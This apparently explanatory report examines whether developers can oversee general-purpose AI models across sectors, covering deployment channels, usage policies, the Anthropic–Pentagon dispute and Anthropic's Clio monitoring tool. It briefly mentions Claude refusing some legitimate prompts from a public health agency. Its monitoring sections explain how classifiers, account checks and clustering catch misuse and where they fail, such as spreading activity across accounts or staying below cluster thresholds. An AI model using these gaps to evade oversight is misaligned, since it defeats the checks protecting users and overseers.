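# Whether AI developers can oversee general-purpose models used across many sectors

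## What it takes to oversee a general model in use

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that its maker releases without one fixed use. The best known are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The same model can write a school essay, check a contract, summarise a patient's notes and repair a payroll program. A customer who buys it for one of these jobs can use it for another without telling anyone.

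Suppose a patient asks a general-purpose model whether she can take two medicines together, a bank analyst has it summarise a borrower's accounts, and a soldier uses it to sort reports about a stretch of road. A wrong answer could do serious damage in each case, but the kind of error would differ. The developer of a credit-scoring program has to oversee only its use in lending. To oversee all three uses, the general model's developer would have to know roughly what these people were doing with it, recognise dangerous mistakes in medicine, lending and military intelligence, choose a remedy, and be able to apply it before the model repeated the mistake.

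The developer is the organisation that trains and releases a model. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own service or workplace. For example, OpenAI is the developer and the American home-improvement chain Lowe's is the deployer of an assistant that runs on OpenAI models, which Lowe's gives to employees at its more than 1,700 stores, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has over a million business customers using ChatGPT*. When someone uses ChatGPT at home, there is no deployer between them and OpenAI.

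Oversight capacity is an organisation's ability to see how people use a model, judge the risk, decide what to do, and do it in time. Developers, deployers and regulators can all have it.

### Seeing, judging, deciding and acting

An organisation can be good at any three of the four abilities in the definition and still fail, so it helps to consider each one separately. The cases below are invented, but they describe ordinary situations.

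Seeing how a model is used means knowing who the customers are, what they ask, what the model answers and, where possible, what happened afterwards. Suppose the soldier's unit runs the model on a network with no connection to the developer. The developer may employ former intelligence officers who would spot a bad analysis at once, and one of them may have the authority and the contractual right to suspend the service. But if the model keeps assigning reports to the wrong road, the developer will find out only from the army or a newspaper, if at all.

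Judging means working out how bad a problem is and how often it is likely to occur. Suppose the developer has the full conversation in which the model told a patient with failing kidneys that an ordinary dose of a common painkiller was safe for her. The reviewer who reads it has no medical training, so she doesn't recognise the error. She sees a courteous, well-organised answer and moves on to the next one. The company could have corrected the model within days if anyone had noticed the error.

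In the bank's case, the developer can't decide what to do. Reviewers notice that the model's summaries leave out footnotes about overdue loans, a former credit officer on the staff explains why that matters, and the engineers can disable the feature in an hour. But the bank is a large customer, and the sales team would rather wait for the next version of the model. The policy team thinks the lawyers should decide. Nobody has clear authority to settle it, so the feature is still running six weeks later.

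Oversight also requires the ability to act on a decision, which a developer sometimes lacks. Suppose a developer has published its model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, for anyone to download. It then learns that a fraud ring is using the model to write letters that imitate its victims' banks. The company's experts understand the scheme, and its chief executive decides the same afternoon to stop it, but the company cannot shut the model off because the copies are on other people's machines.

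A developer therefore needs all four abilities for adequate oversight, because a failure in any one lets the harm continue. What counts as "in time" in the definition also depends on the harm. A month's delay may be tolerable when a model marks essays too generously, but too long when it is helping a fraud ring.

### Neighbouring activities that also go by the name of oversight

Developers test their models before release and often cite these tests when asked how they keep their products safe, but the tests only show what a model did in the situations the testers set up. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, the wording of prompts, the tools connected to them and the other software around them. A bank that links a model to its payment system has therefore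 created a combination that the testers never examined. Testing can make later oversight easier by showing the developer what to watch for, but monitoring the model in use is separate work.

A doctor who reads a model's draft letter before signing it is overseeing one letter. She works for the deployer and knows the patient, and she may well catch a mistake that no one at the developer would have noticed. But she can't know that the same mistake appeared at four hundred other practices that morning. A developer that can see how the model is used across practices might know this, while knowing nothing about her patient.

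Research usually called scalable oversight looks at how people can give a model reliable feedback during training when its tasks are too hard for them to check unaided. Success would produce a better-behaved model, but it would not establish who had bought the model, what they were using it for, or who could withdraw their access.

### Why generality raises the demand

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gave the classic account of what a controller needs in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety holds that a controller must have at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances it must counter. For example, a thermostat that can only turn on the heating can't cool a room in a heatwave.

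Suppose a controller faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, and that using the same response for two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes. The controller has to use at least one response for D/R or more disturbances, so there will be at least D/R different outcomes. A developer that handles twelve kinds of problem with three responses (warn the customer, restrict the account, close the account) will therefore get at least four different outcomes, however it matches responses to problems. If only one outcome is acceptable, the developer needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of problem.

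Generality increases D. A program that reads mammograms can miss a tumour, raise a false alarm, receive a poor image or attach the result to the wrong patient, and its developer can list most of the possible failures and prepare for each one. For a general-purpose model, the length of the list is roughly the number of fields multiplied by the number of kinds of user and the number of kinds of failure. In a hypothetical case with five kinds of user and ten kinds of failure, one field has fifty combinations and twenty fields have a thousand.

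Ordinary risk management keeps the list of disturbances short by requiring the maker to state at the outset the product's purpose, sector and conditions of use. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. They argue that the people responsible for a general model must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone might misuse their systems. On that account, developers lack a full list of disturbances as well as enough responses.

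The list also grows after release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), an analysis of the company's own usage data, reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks the longer they have it. New products widen the range further. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which run continuously and act without a prompt. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), they watch a user's email and calendar, browse the web on their own remote computer, sign in to websites with the user's permission and pay for purchases that the user confirms. Somebody still has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but a dot can make mistakes directly in a user's inbox.

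Ashby's law settles less than this may suggest. The number of disturbances depends on how finely one divides them, so nobody can calculate D for a real model. More importantly, the count assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different results, which is often false. A refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent has much the same result whether a student or a bank clerk asks, so one rule covers a great many cases. Switching the model off would stop every harmful use with one response, though it would also stop the patient's and the analyst's legitimate questions. How much harder generality makes oversight therefore depends on how many problems are alike across fields. The law also sets only a minimum, since a developer with enough responses still has to tell the disturbances apart and know which response fits each.

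### Users, revenue and staff

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI announcements collected in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Mediasat reports that by 2 December 2026 it had over 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people were paying. Businesses also adopted OpenAI's models quickly. OpenAI counted one million paying business customers in November 2025, in fields including financial services, healthcare and retail, and by the end of July 2026 it claimed that its models reached more than two million businesses, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

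OpenAI's staff also grew, from 375 employees to 770 during 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. By March 2026 it had 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify, cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. These figures give about 130,000 weekly users per employee in late 2023 and about 200,000 in early 2026. If OpenAI met its hiring target, the ratio would fall to about 150,000 at the end of 2026.

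The number of users per employee rose less than one might expect, because the company grew too. But there were already 130,000 users per employee in 2023, so staff could read only a small fraction of the conversations, and automated tools must have done most of the monitoring from early on. A count of weekly users also leaves out how much each person uses the model, and it misses people who use it through another company's product, such as a bank's customers.

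Anthropic's figures diverge far more. Most of them come from the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A close reading of the prospectus in the newsletter thezvi gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026.

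The initial number of staff is less certain. Pasricha reports 300 employees at the end of 2023, Fortune reports fewer than 200 in late 2023, and Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, estimates 729 for the last quarter of that year in *How many employees does Anthropic have?* Depending on the estimate, the workforce had grown between sevenfold and a little over twenty-six-fold by September 2026, while annual revenue had grown more than eight-hundredfold.

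The comparison is firmer for the most recent year. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year to Anthropic rose twelvefold, from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 in September 2026, according to Financial Express. The company had more than 2,000 employees in November 2025 (Pasricha, 2025, *Anthropic*), and its staff has since grown to about two and a half times that size. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint.

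Revenue roughly tracks use because Anthropic charges mainly by consumption, but prices change and some customers pay for more expensive models. Headcount is an imperfect measure of capacity because it includes salespeople and researchers and doesn't show how many employees review use. Employees may also get through much more work now than in 2023, since Anthropic reports that its own models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. That gain is far less clear for judging a kidney patient's prescription than for writing code. Still, a company whose number of large customers grows twelvefold in a year has many new uses to learn about, and most of the employees who would learn about them are new.

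According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. Applied to the nine-month figure, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least four times what the company earned in 2024. The estimate shows how much business a developer can do with customers who break its rules. It doesn't measure danger to patients or borrowers, since Mint thinks it probably includes rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers.

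Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that using AI in its own research may advance its models' capabilities faster than it can build matching safety measures, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports. CoinGape's *Anthropic Files S-1 For IPO Ahead of Proposed November Nasdaq Debut* quotes a further warning that "expansion of use cases could further increase the risk that our models cause harm". These warnings deserve only modest weight because companies fill the risk section of a prospectus with everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's section lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages.

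### Who should do the overseeing

One of three main views is that developers can oversee use centrally, because only they can look across all their customers, they can change a model for everyone at once, and automated tools let them scale up their responses faster than they can hire staff. This view is most persuasive if misuse and error look much the same across fields.

Others would give the work to deployers and sector regulators, who already have some of the duties by law. A hospital, for example, has to deal only with what goes wrong in hospitals, and it employs people who can recognise a bad prescription. But it depends on the developer to tell it how the model works and what has gone wrong elsewhere.

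The third view is that nobody, at the developer or elsewhere, can yet oversee a general model in use, and that developers should therefore release their models for fewer uses until somebody can. In Ashby's terms, this lowers D instead of raising R. People with a good use for the model in a field that the developer has closed off would lose access to it, and they may include the patient with her question about two medicines.

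## How models reach different sectors, and what the developer still controls

The patient, the bank analyst and the soldier could all be using the same model, but the developer's control over each use depends on the deployment channel, which is the route by which a model reaches its users. The patient opens an app that the developer runs. The bank's software sends documents to the developer's servers, or to a cloud company's. The soldier's copy runs on a military network that the developer can't access.

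### The channels one by one

A consumer app such as ChatGPT gives the developer the most control. The company runs the servers, holds the account and processes every message, so it can warn the patient, change how the model answers everyone's questions about medicines, or close her account. But she may not mention her kidney disease, and the company won't learn whether she took the tablets. Someone who loses an account can often open another with a new email address.

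Businesses often use a programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive its answers. The developer still runs the model and can disable a customer's key, the code that identifies that customer. But the developer mostly can't see the people behind the customer's software. If a bank sends a borrower's accounts and asks for a summary, the developer can't tell whether someone will use the summary to refuse a loan or to prepare for a meeting. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes API providers' view of downstream use as narrow. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes its models for download and so has some interest in pointing out the limits of API access, but the observation is hard to dispute.

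Disabling a key can also cut off a thousand harmless users along with the one who caused the trouble. And the developer may know some customers less well than others. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customer verification varies by access channel, according to the business news outlet NDTV Profit.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell other developers' models. A bank that buys access this way may have its account with the cloud company, and what the developer sees depends on who runs the servers. Amazon stated in its 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for reselling models, that the makers of the models had no access to customers' prompts. Those developers rely on Amazon to notice misuse and close the account, though they can set conditions for the resale and withhold later models. If the developer runs the servers and the cloud company only handles sales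 and billing, the developer can see about as much as it does when customers use its own interface.

A sector product is a version that the developer packages for one field, with its own terms, data connections or safeguards. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Anthropic has versions of Claude for finance, education and government. Through these products, the developer learns what field its customers work in, which it may not learn from an ordinary API key, and can fit the safeguards to that field.

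In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Sector products address this problem. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The case also shows that offering a sector product doesn't ensure that everyone in the sector will use it.

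A sector product doesn't have its own technical route either. ChatGPT Health reaches people through OpenAI's app, where the company can see and change a lot. Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national-security agencies, can run on a closed network, where the customer or a contractor operates the model without the developer having access. The developer can supply a new model for that network, but someone else has to install it.

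With downloadable weights, the developer can't shut the model off, as in the case of the fraud ring. Tse and colleagues explain that the developer also can no longer observe how people use the model or trace misuse to its source. Users can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and malicious users can remove its safeguards this way. Even fine-tuning on harmless material can accidentally weaken the safeguards. If the developer fixes a flaw, the fix only helps users who install the new version. Many developers that publish weights also sell access to the same model through an API, but a customer who loses that access can download the model.

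How much this loss of control matters depends partly on the model's size. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. They also list benefits that depend on the developer's lack of control. A hospital can keep its patients' records on its own premises, and outside researchers can inspect the model without the developer's permission. The hospital may choose such a model mainly because the developer can't monitor how it's used.

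| Channel | What the developer can see | What it can change | Whether it can cut off use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Conversations and account details, but not what the user does next | The model and its safeguards, for everyone | Yes, one account at a time |
| Programming interface | Prompts and answers, unless the contract limits storage; little about the customer's own users | The model and its safeguards | Yes, but usually for the whole customer |
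| Cloud reseller | Possibly no prompts at all, if the reseller runs the servers | The versions it supplies | Often only through the reseller |
| Sector product | The customer's field, plus whatever the underlying channel shows | Terms and safeguards for that field, before release at least | Depends on the underlying channel |
| Closed network | Only what the customer tells it | Only the next model, if the customer installs it | No, though it can refuse to supply new models |
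| Downloadable weights | Only what users or outsiders report | Only later releases | No |

### Zero data retention

Even when the developer runs the servers, a customer can use a contract to limit what the developer can review later. Under a zero data retention term, the developer discards the customer's prompts and outputs once it has sent the answer. An automated program called a classifier may still check each prompt for signs of misuse while the developer's computers process it. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept API prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and customers needed its approval to opt out.

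The developer therefore cannot review past conversations. If a doctor reports a dangerous dose that the model recommended three weeks ago, a developer with stored conversations could search them for the same advice at other practices, count the cases and send a warning. A developer under zero data retention has only the copy that the doctor supplies. It would also struggle to notice someone who divided a harmful project into dozens of innocent-looking requests over several weeks, because no single request would reveal the project.

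The developer still knows who pays and how much they use, and it can run checks as the text passes through and disable a customer's key. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, but not their conversations.

Customers have good reasons to want zero data retention. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI said that the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because there was nothing to preserve. Organisations with confidential material, such as hospitals and law firms, are the most likely to ask for this protection, and many of them can do serious damage if they make mistakes. The developer therefore probably has the fewest records in some of the places where they would be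 most useful.

### Usage policies and whom they bind

A usage policy is the developer's published rules on what people may do with its models. Anthropic has never offered a customer a model without one, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in its case against the Pentagon. These policies usually start by listing uses that are off limits to ordinary customers, such as making weapons, sexually exploiting children or running scams. They then allow certain other uses on conditions, mostly in fields where bad advice can make someone lose their health, money or liberty.

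OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set those conditions differently in the policies in force at the end of 2025. All three revise their policies, so some clauses may have changed since.

OpenAI's October 2025 policy applied one set of rules to all its products. It prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. It also barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as credit, insurance, education and medicine without human review.

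Anthropic's September 2025 policy set extra conditions for high-risk uses, including those in law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing. A qualified professional had to review the model's advice or decision before it took effect, and the customer had to tell people that AI had helped produce it. These conditions applied only when the output went to consumers, so business-to-business uses were exempt.

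Google's December 2024 policy was shorter. It prohibited automated decisions that seriously harmed a person's rights in high-risk fields if no human supervised them. Google reserved the right to make exceptions, such as for educational or scientific purposes.

If the bank's analyst uses a summary internally, Anthropic's extra conditions don't apply, but they would if the bank sent the model's financial advice straight to the borrower. OpenAI's and Google's rules instead covered how the bank made its decision, so automatically refusing a loan without human review could break either company's rules even if the borrower never saw the model's output.

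The condition about professionals is hard to apply to the patient at home, because there is no hospital between her and the developer to provide one. When news reports suggested that OpenAI's October 2025 policy would stop ChatGPT from discussing health, Karan Singhal, who led the company's health work, replied that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed and that it would keep helping people understand medical information. In practice, then, the condition applies mainly to businesses that build services for others.

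The developer can't easily check whether a business meets the conditions. If a bank's loan officer is supposed to review a decision, the developer would see the same prompts and answers whether she studied the file for an hour or clicked "approve" without opening it.

Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* shows how a developer can pass this work to the customer. Under this contract, American schools and teachers may use Anthropic's API and related services for education. The school must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should check them first. It must also warn its staff not to rely on factual claims without checking them, and answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how it is using the model.

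The data agreement attached to the contract divides responsibility for pupils' records in a similar way. The school decides what to submit and must make sure it has the legal authority to submit it. If a security breach at Anthropic exposes pupils' data, Anthropic must tell the school within 48 hours, and the school must then notify the people affected. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the model's answers, and it limits most of its liability to $100 or the last year's fees, whichever is greater. If someone sues Anthropic because the school broke the usage policy, the school must defend the company unless state law forbids it.

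Anthropic keeps substantial powers in return. It can suspend a school that it reasonably believes is breaking the rules. When the contract ends, it must delete the school's data within thirty days, but it may keep whatever it needs to combat harmful use. It has less power to write new rules, because it can't materially change the usage policy for a public school during the current order without the school's agreement, unless the law requires the change. If Anthropic discovered partway through an order that a permitted way of marking essays was harming pupils, it might have to wait until renewal to ban the practice, or find an existing rule that covered it.

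This contract is sensible in many ways, since a school knows its pupils and Anthropic doesn't. The right to ask questions also lets Anthropic learn about uses that the prompts don't reveal. But the answers will come from the school, which may not know that a teacher is pasting the model's comments onto essays without reading them.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to an order by Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco, Anthropic allowed the department more uses than it allowed commercial customers, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Throughout, it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,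 in which weapons attack people without human control.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a new platform for the department's staff. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the model was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be legal and still be dangerous.

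On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designations followed in early March, under two statutes.

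The Pentagon's argument is serious. Officers answer through the chain of command to an elected president, and Congress and the courts decide what the law allows. It would be strange for an AI company's unelected executives to direct lawful military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, raised the practical worry that a military that depends on a model can't plan properly if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses of it.

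A contract rule may also turn out to be unclear in the field. Anthropic and the Pentagon had already disagreed about whether their contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in the California case that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role in military operations. If Michael's account is right, an Anthropic executive might have had to decide by phone whether an operation could use Claude, which is close to what the Pentagon feared.

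Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That is a fair answer for the two prohibitions themselves. A supplier who says before the sale what its product isn't fit for is not giving anyone orders, and the buyer can go elsewhere, although switching takes time. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and in June Michael said that it was about two-thirds of the way through switching to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon's argument is strong against case-by-case permission, but much weaker against fixed limits that it knew about when it started using the model.

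### A right to forbid and a way to know

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about what Anthropic could forbid, but Anthropic had no independent way to check whether the Pentagon was complying. In April 2026, Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified military networks (Associated Press, 2026). It added in its brief that it had no continuing access to those models, could not operate any monitoring system on them, and could influence their behavior only before the Pentagon deployed them.

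Judge Lin accepted this evidence, which the government had not rebutted. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and the scoring system can't affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. It also can't update a model the way a company updates ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it. Lin described the usage policy for the department as "a purely contractual limit".

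Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying that it lacked control, since the Pentagon was accusing it of having too much. The government had every reason to prove Anthropic wrong, and few claims about what a developer can't do have faced such hostile examination. But the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis of the second case by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

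So if the soldier's unit had connected Claude to a system that chose and attacked targets by itself, Anthropic would have had the right to object but no way to discover the breach on its own. Even if someone else had reported it, the company could not have switched the model off. It could have complained, gone to court or refused to supply the next version, but the installed copy would have kept working. If the Pentagon had won everything it asked for in the negotiations, Anthropic would have lost the right to object, and its ability to see how the model was used would not have changed.

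### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Under the ruling, the department could choose another supplier but could not label Anthropic a saboteur without evidence.

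At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the department can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The argument has some merit, given the limits of testing before release, but it applies equally to every other company's models. Lin noted that the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than theirs.

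In the second case, however, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that using training to build restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had been "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system would fail when it was needed, MeriTalk reports.

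The two courts don't really disagree about what Anthropic can do after deployment. The Washington majority considered what Anthropic can do before deployment, when it decides what the model will refuse, and the possibility of later updates. The majority is right that this is a form of control, and on a closed network it may be the only technical control the developer has. But it is crude. A model can refuse a request that openly describes an illegal wiretap, but someone who asks it to label the vehicles in a photograph need not mention whether a person or a machine will decide what to do about them.

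If the ruling stands, a developer that uses this control may be penalized for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Judge Karen Henderson argued in her dissent that Congress had meant to stop foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a threat.

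Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Unless the court reverses its decision, the designation remains in force for defence contracts despite Anthropic's victory in California.

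Meanwhile the Pentagon has been putting models from OpenAI and Google on its classified networks. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the department, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His opinion is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI had just taken the work his company lost. Such a layer might block some forbidden requests automatically. But OpenAI would learn from it how the military was using the model only if someone shared the results with the company, and nobody shared Claude Gov's risk scores with Anthropic.

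## What developers can detect by monitoring use

When a developer runs the servers, it can monitor use by examining what people send to a model, what the model answers and how accounts behave. But a method that is good at detecting a fraud ring may be nearly useless for finding a wrong drug dose in one of the model's answers.

### Misuse, error and harm

Misuse is use that breaks the developer's rules. A fraud ring that uses a model to write letters imitating its victims' banks is misusing it even if nobody falls for the letters. An error is a wrong or unsuitable answer, such as advising a patient with failing kidneys to take a painkiller that is unsafe for her, and it can occur when the user has broken no rule. Harm is loss or injury, and it can follow from misuse, an error, or a correct answer that the user misunderstood.

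Misuse often leaves traces in the conversation, because people have to tell the model something about what they want. Errors also leave traces, but only a reader who knows the right answer will recognise them. Harm may leave no trace if it happens after the conversation ends. If a patient takes tablets on a chatbot's advice and her kidneys fail, her last message may still be "thank you", and a developer with a complete record of the conversation would see no sign of the injury. Hospital staff would see the injury but might never learn that she had asked a chatbot.

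Clio, a monitoring tool built at Anthropic, can show what people discuss with Claude, but not what they go on to do. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), who built the tool, count this among its basic limits in their paper, *Clio*.

A developer can learn something about outcomes by surveying users. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) included the first results of a survey that the company linked to data on how respondents used Claude. The survey covered people's expectations and experiences, though, and a similar survey about harm from medical advice would work only if patients knew that the advice had made them ill and were well enough to reply.

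Errors are easier to count, at least roughly. Anthropic (2026) had Claude read anonymised transcripts from November 2025 and judge how successful it had been. This can work when a user complains that a program still crashes. But a model that gets a dose wrong may well repeat the mistake when it assesses the transcript. A badly worded question can also inflate the count. If researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find fault even where it behaved well, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

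### From a single message to an investigation

Developers usually combine several kinds of monitoring because each one misses things. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence in depth and compares it to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another. It also concludes that monitoring can prevent some undesired behaviour but has substantial limitations.

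The first layer is usually a classifier that scores each message. The developer chooses a score above which the system blocks or flags the message. A lower cut-off catches more misuse but also causes more false alarms. A classifier does best when the wording itself shows the danger, as in a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. It does worse with the fraud ring, because a single letter about a blocked payment looks much like one a real bank might send.

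The developer can then look at the whole account, including when it opened, who pays for it, how much it sends, and whether it shares payment details with accounts the developer has already closed. An account that opened yesterday and has been used to write four thousand letters in the names of thirty banks is suspicious even if the classifier flagged none of them.

A careful fraud ring would spread the letters over hundreds of accounts. To catch it, the developer has to compare conversations across accounts and group similar ones, which is called clustering.

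Human investigators come last because their time is the most expensive. They read suspicious conversations, look for links between accounts and decide whether the pattern is misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, which it found through automated safeguards and staff investigations. The total does not show how many such accounts it missed.

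### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, does the clustering. Its purpose is to turn up patterns that nobody thought to search for.

Suppose the patient's conversation is in a sample of 100,000. A small, cheap version of Claude summarizes it in a sentence or two, such as "The user asked whether two medicines are safe together". The model is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. It can also answer set questions, such as what language the user wrote in or how worrying the exchange is on a scale of 1 to 5.

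Another program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard method, k-means, then sorts the lists into k groups. It picks k centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its group, repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample but keeps the exact values secret, because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out without it forming its own group.

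A more capable version of Claude reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then gives the group a name that distinguishes it. The patient's group might be named "Check whether medicines interact". Clio then sorts the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

The research version of Clio also discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes any remaining labels that contain private information. The analyst sees labels and totals but not the patient's words.

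Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost $48.81 in 2024, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Their main survey of general use covered one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 17 and 24 October 2024. More than 10% were about developing web and mobile applications. Writing, research and education each accounted for 6% to 10%.

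### How well it works

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about unethical or dangerous subjects. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

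Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so it is useful to check Clio on real conversations too. When people compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out some requests from long conversations about several subjects. If a patient brought up her medicines halfway through a chat about holiday plans, Clio could therefore group the conversation under travel and miss the part about medicines.

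These scores measure whether Clio identifies what a conversation is about. They don't measure whether Claude gave the patient the right dose or how much misuse Clio would catch in practice.

To test privacy protection, the researchers used a model to rate how easily someone could identify a person or small group from the text. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. The model found none in the final group descriptions. It had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 examples.

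The minimum group size that protects the patient's privacy would also hide one person planning an attack. Anthropic therefore runs a different version of Clio for safety work, without the minimum size or the final privacy check, and staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that only a small number of authorised employees can see these results.

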